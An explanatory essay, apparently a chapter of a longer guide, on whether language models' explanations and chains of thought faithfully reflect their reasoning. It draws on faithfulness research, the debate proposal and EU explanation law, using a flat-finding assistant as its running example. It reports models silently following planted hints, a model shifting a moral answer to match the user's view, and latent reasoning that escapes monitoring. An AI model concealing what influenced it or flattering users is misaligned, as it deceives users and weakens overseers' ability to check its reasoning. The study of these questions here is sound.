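Christiano thought the systems of the time were too limited for studying the second obstacle, so he proposed studying it in people. The test involves a few experts, a judge who knows little about their subject, and a hard question. In one of his examples, physicists help an undergraduate predict the result of a new experiment. The judge controls what the experts are rewarded for. For instance, the judge could ask one expert for a recommendation, ask a second to argue against it, and reward whichever is more persuasive. After perhaps two to eight hours, the researchers compare the judge's answer with the one the experts would have given, or with the correct answer if somebody knows it.

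He asked whether explanations could serve as a standard for AI systems. Under his proposal, an action is good to the extent that a person would judge it good after hearing a detailed explanation of its advantages, disadvantages and alternatives. The systems would try to make these explanations as compelling as possible, so the method can't rely on the systems being honest. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) turned the contest between experts into a way of training AI systems. Two systems take turns making short statements, and a human judges which gave the most true and useful information.

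If one system argued for Mill Lane and another argued against it, the second would have a good reason to mention the pub in the last line of the listing, and the client would probably make a better choice. But neither would have to reveal why the first system picked Mill Lane, because Christiano's explanations only have to justify a choice.

He acknowledged that his test covers only people's ability to evaluate explanations, and that getting AI systems to explain themselves is a separate problem. He also expected unfamiliar ways of thinking to cause more trouble than a large gap in ability. A small example of an unfamiliar way of thinking is how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, estimating the sum roughly and working out the last digit separately. *Research directions in AI control*, Christiano's research agenda, says that his preferred approach requires people to understand the plans and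 beliefs of AI systems, and that nobody knows how to solve the equivalent problem even between humans.

### Do larger models rely less on what they write?

Evidence from 2023 suggested that more capable models explained themselves less faithfully. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers with and without a chain of thought. If the answer was the same either way, the model probably hadn't needed the text. On seven of eight sets of multiple-choice questions, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. On addition problems, chosen so that the researchers could control the difficulty, larger models relied less on the written steps, and models of any size relied on them less when the problem was easier. Lanham and colleagues concluded that people who need faithful reasoning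 may have to choose a less capable model.

That advice would be awkward for the client, who would have to hire a worse assistant because it needs to take notes. It also assumes that an assistant's reliance on its notes is a sign that they are faithful. A model that didn't need its notes could still write accurate ones, and Lanham and colleagues accept that reasoning written after a conclusion can be faithful. They had no independent way to observe how the models reached their answers.

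*Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) tested the finding on other models. This revealed a flaw in the measure, according to Xin's *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026). A weak model that tends to pick option A will often give the same answer with or without a chain of thought, which makes its reasoning look unfaithful. Correcting for this habit made small models look much more faithful. The corrected score also rose and fell with accuracy, so it may have been measuring ability instead of faithfulness.

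Xin then used a task in which every correct step is known. A model tracks four letters in four boxes through a series of swaps and writes down the new arrangement after each swap. Xin replaced one arrangement with a wrong one and let the model continue. If the final answer followed from the wrong arrangement, the model was relying on the text. The smallest Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion parameters, followed the change 16% to 18% of the time, while the 14-billion-parameter models did so 97% to 100% of the time. When Xin asked for the answer alone, even the most capable models did no better than chance on problems with four or more swaps.

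The difficulty of the problems probably explains why the two experiments point in opposite directions. A large model can skip steps it doesn't need, but when it can't solve a problem without written steps, it uses them more consistently than a small model does. As models improve, they can solve harder problems without written steps. With only two swaps, the smallest fine-tuned Qwen3 model was right 9% of the time without them, and the largest was right 58% of the time. A developer might trust a chain of thought about the cost of both flats over two years because today's model can't do the sums without it. The next model might be able to, so the developer would have to check again.

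Xin's evidence comes from one artificial task and 25 models, none with more than 14 billion parameters. It shows how reliance can grow with size, but not how the largest current models behave.

### What improves with size

Larger models are generally better at identifying what affected their answers. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness*, tested 75 models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. The researchers inserted a word into a question, then checked whether the model's answer changed and whether its explanation mentioned the word. An earlier test had counted only how many influential words the explanations mentioned, so a model could get a perfect score by repeating the whole question. Siegel and colleagues used a correlation instead:

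$$\phi = \text{corr}(E, I)$$

Here $I$ is 1 if the inserted word changed the answer and 0 if it didn't, and $E$ is 1 if the explanation mentioned the word and 0 if it didn't. An explanation that repeats every word gets no credit, because it mentions unimportant words as often as important ones.

Larger and more capable models did better on this measure and on the others in the study, but they still made strange mistakes. One model with 72 billion parameters was asked whether a passage implied that a man sweeping the ground was outdoors. It answered with near certainty that the passage didn't settle the question. When the researchers described a building in the passage as "greyish", the model answered with near certainty that he was outdoors, and its explanation never mentioned the word.

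*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) also found that the odds of a faithful explanation roughly doubled with each doubling of a model's size. A model that explained itself faithfully in 20% of cases (odds of one to four) would do so in about 33% (odds of one to two) at twice the size. The study presents this as a description of average results, so it doesn't prove that size alone caused the improvement.

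The trend seems to weaken among the strongest models. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations became steadily more useful for predicting behaviour with model size across six Qwen3 models, but they found no clear trend among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Having models reason harder brought little further benefit.

A newer model can also differ greatly from an older one of the same size. Perez (2026), in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, gave models data about a place and then asked a question that contained a false premise. Gemma 4 kept to the data six times as often as a Gemma 3 model of the same size. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters kept to it more often than a Gemma 3 model with 12 billion. These results concern faithfulness to supplied information, not to a model's own workings, but they show how little a developer can infer from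 a parameter count.

### What needs specific training

Size helps a model much less with acknowledging what influenced its answer. *Lie to Me* compared reasoning models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters and found that training method and model family were better predictors than size of whether a model would acknowledge a planted hint.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, compared the effects of size and training directly. They gave models hints such as the user's own opinion, and had a second model read each chain of thought and predict what the answer would have been without the hint. If the chain of thought misled this reader, the model being trained rewrote it to state the hint's influence openly. Training then made the rewritten version more likely and the original less likely. The researchers scored the result with

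$$G = \sqrt{\text{share of real influences detected} \times (1 - \text{share of false alarms})}$$

so a model couldn't do well just by blaming a hint every time. On kinds of hint that the training hadn't included, Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 235 billion parameters both scored 35% before training. Afterwards, the smaller one scored 61% and the larger one 70%. Size had made no difference to disclosure by itself, but it helped the model learn.

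The training doesn't stop a model from following the hint. One user had eaten a doughnut her husband was saving for himself, and thought she had done nothing seriously wrong. The trained model's reasoning favoured the opposite view, but then included a plan to adjust the response "to align with your perspective". This is still a poor way to answer a moral question, but the user can now see that the model changed its answer to match her view.

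Instructions worked less well than training. For the largest Qwen3 model, training beat the best prompt by 25 points, even though that prompt described the test in detail. But training helped much less with hints that warned against an answer, raising the score only from 53% to 57%, than with hints that recommended one, where the score rose from 34% to 72%. A system trained this way might admit that an expert's advice to "take Station Road" had swayed it, but not that advice to "avoid Mill Lane" had. When Hase and Potts trained a model on varied questions without planted hints, predictions about its behaviour became only about two points more accurate.

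A developer can therefore expect some improvement from choosing a more capable model, but still has to train it to disclose what influenced its answers and test that disclosure on each kind of influence that matters. Introspection fine-tuning was similarly limited, as it taught small models to locate a disturbance but not to explain a decision.

### Access to the model and its reasoning

Suppose a letting agency builds a flat-finding assistant in December 2026. It can download a model's weights (its parameters), or it can send requests to another company's model through an interface. With the weights, the agency can read and alter activations, fine-tune the model and keep the same version indefinitely. Through an interface, it can change the request and run it again, but it usually can't see the activations. Some companies also let customers fine-tune their models, and Plunkett and colleagues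 fine-tuned GPT-4o this way. Many of the most capable models are available only through an interface, so the agency may have to accept a less capable assistant to get one it can inspect.

Access to a model's reasoning is separate from access to its weights. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study in which language models took an economics exam, classified 42 models by whether they returned their reasoning separately from the answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has open weights, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has closed weights, both did so by default. Claude Opus 4.7 returned no separate reasoning under the study's settings, but might have under others.

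The reasoning may contain things the answer leaves out. In a rough keyword count, *Lie to Me* found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only about 28.6% of final answers. If the agency's interface returns only answers, its staff will miss most of these acknowledgements.

The agency also has to decide how the system will learn about its clients. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models information about a user's preferences, either in the user's message or through a tool, as if the system had looked it up. The information was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, notes or browsing history. Among answers that followed the preference, the researchers counted how often the chain of thought recorded a decision to follow it.

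All 15 models recorded it less often when the information came from a tool instead of a message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap between messages and tools ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. The problem persisted even in the largest model, which had 1.6 trillion parameters. Telling the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap for seven of them, but sometimes only because they became less open about what users had told them directly. Another language model judged the chains of thought, and a second judge gave higher figures but found the same pattern.

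If the client writes "I work from home", the system's reasoning may well record that this affected the choice. If the system learns this from the client's emails instead, it is more likely to use the fact without recording that it did. The agency should therefore store the source of each fact about a client, so that an explanation doesn't depend on whether the model's reasoning includes the fact.

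### Reasoning that leaves no text

A current model has to write down a result from its top layers before its lower layers can use it. A developer could remove this restriction by feeding the top layer's activations straight back into the model as its next input. The model could then work through a long series of steps without writing any of them down.

A model of this kind might solve Xin's box problems without leaving an arrangement that anyone could read. Researchers could still change its activations partway through and see whether the answer changed, but they would first have to find out which activations represented which box. In the case of the flats, the agency would lose any note about the railway, but it would keep the action log and could still rerun the request. If it had access to the weights, it could also try a tool that puts activations into words.

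Developers who care about explanations have a good reason to avoid models that reason without writing a chain of thought, even if such models are faster or more capable. Written reasoning gives people something to check, though it doesn't guarantee openness, as GPT-6 Astra's lower monitorability shows. The choice is also hard to reverse, because developers can't recover reasoning that the model never wrote down.

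### What a tested explanation costs

To test whether the railway mattered, the agency needs several runs of the request with it and several without. The total cost of testing a set of details this way is

$$\text{cost} = c\,n\,(m + 1)$$

where $c$ is the cost of one run, $n$ is the number of runs of each version, and $m$ is the number of details tested. The extra 1 is for the original request.

Suppose a run costs 2p and the agency tests five details, including the railway, the rent and the order of the listings. With 20 runs of each version, it needs 120 runs, which cost £2.40. The result is still imprecise. If the system picks Mill Lane about half the time, the standard error, a measure of how far the observed share is likely to be from the true one, is

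$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{20}} \approx 0.11$$

or 11 percentage points. Reducing it to five points takes 100 runs of each version, or £12 in total. That might be worth paying before the client signs a lease, but hardly before a viewing. People make the same trade, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out: new doctors have to explain their decisions to senior colleagues, but experienced ones don't, because their time is worth more and they make fewer mistakes.

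Training costs more at the start but can improve every later explanation. Hase and Potts describe a small training run that raised a 20-billion-parameter model's score from 0.47 to 0.82 in two and a half hours, for about $6.25. At that price, paying to train a model to disclose hints is easier than finding out what influences it on real requests.

The agency can't run any of these tests later unless it has stored the request, the listings as they were on the day, the developer's instructions, the settings and the exact version of the model. Landlords edit their listings, and rerunning the request on the edited text won't explain the original booking.

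### When an update invalidates earlier tests

A test result applies to the version of the model that produced it. Even compressing a model can change the result, although the compressed copy is nominally the same model. Xin stored the parameters of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model less precisely to save memory. This modestly reduced the share of problems the model tracked correctly up to the changed step, from 96% to 88%, and the share of changes it followed, from 91% to 87%.

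A new generation or a round of fine-tuning can make a much bigger difference. The agency should therefore keep a fixed set of requests, with and without details such as the railway, and run it after every update. It should also add new tests from time to time, because old tests become less useful as models improve, as happened with obvious hints.

To explain an earlier decision, the agency needs the version of the model that made it. If the agency has the weights, it can keep a copy. If it reaches the model through an interface, the company that owns the model may withdraw that version, and the agency could no longer rerun the booking at Mill Lane. It might ask the new model why "it" chose Mill Lane, but the new model would be explaining another model's choice.

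### How the law handles a moving standard

In 2017, Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommended holding machines to the human standard for now. EU law partly avoids fixing a standard by referring to the technology available. Article 25 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, requires organisations that handle personal data to build in measures that protect the regulation's principles, including transparency, "taking into account the state of the art" as well as cost and risk. The duty applies both when they design a system and while they use it. An agency can't justify an outdated method in 2030 just by saying it was normal in 2026, but it also needn't adopt a method whose cost is out of proportion to the risk.

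Article 8 of the EU's AI Act similarly ties the requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, to the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Action logs and reruns with one detail changed would probably meet that standard. Natural language autoencoders probably wouldn't yet, since researchers still disagree about how far to trust their descriptions.

The right to an explanation has no such clause. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people affected by certain automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated check had rated her as a poor credit risk. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure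 and principles "actually applied" to her data.

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. If a company objects that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

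The judgment concerned a credit score, but its reasoning is also relevant to language models. An explanation must describe what was "actually applied", which rules out a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the decision, and it must be intelligible, which rules out a list of activations. A tested statement such as "with an income £200 higher, you would have been accepted" comes closest to meeting both requirements. The Court didn't say how often a rerun would have to confirm such a statement, which matters for a system that may answer differently each time.

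Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part that a high-risk system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies when the decision has legal or similarly serious effects and the person believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation using the system must provide the explanation. It may have only an interface to somebody else's model, so before buying the system it should settle what records and tests the supplier will provide.

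It has become less clear when people can rely on Article 86. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for the uses Article 86 covers, such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties and has applied since 2 August 2026 under the Act's general timetable. But the postponement, as the European Commission proposed it, includes the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, so the right may have little practical effect before December 2027.

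None of these rights is likely to cover the choice between two viewings, which has no legal or similarly serious effect on the client. They could matter if the client applied for Mill Lane and the landlord's software rejected the application automatically because of a credit score.

### What an agency could build in December 2026

The table shows what a developer could offer for each part of an account in December 2026.

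| Part of the account | Technique available | Evidence | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the system understood the request | Restating the request before acting | Little direct testing, but the client knows what they meant | The system must ask before it books anything |
| What it did | An action log, with a summary linked to the entries | Strong for actions that pass through other software | The software must record every action, and the model must be unable to alter the record |
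| Why it made the choice | Reruns with one detail changed, and explanations from a model trained on such results | Explanations removed 11% to 37% of observers' mistakes for Mayne and colleagues; training improved disclosure of hints for Hase and Potts | The developer must keep the request and the model version, and pay for enough runs |
| What it left out or is unsure of | A list of failed steps from the log, and a separate report trained for honesty | Modest gains from OpenAI's training on confessions | The system or other software must have detected the gap |

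An agency with only an interface could use most of these techniques. It could ask whether "better" means better to live in, keep a log of the map searches, and rerun the request to find out whether the railway or the order of the listings decided the choice. It couldn't check the activations for signs of a misunderstanding, so it would depend on the client to correct a bad restatement.

With the weights, the agency could make that check and train the model to report when somebody's recommendation had influenced its choice. But if getting the weights meant using a less capable model, the assistant might choose worse flats. The stronger model with a good log is probably the better choice for a service that only books viewings, but if the service signs leases, the agency would have more reason to give up some ability for a model it can inspect and keep.

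The last row of the table would remain the weakest with either model. If the system overlooked the pub below Mill Lane, the log would record that the model had received the whole listing and that no step had failed. Reruns would test only the details somebody had thought to change. The agency could have a second model check the listings for drawbacks the first had missed, much as Christiano's second expert argues against the first. But both models might miss the same line.
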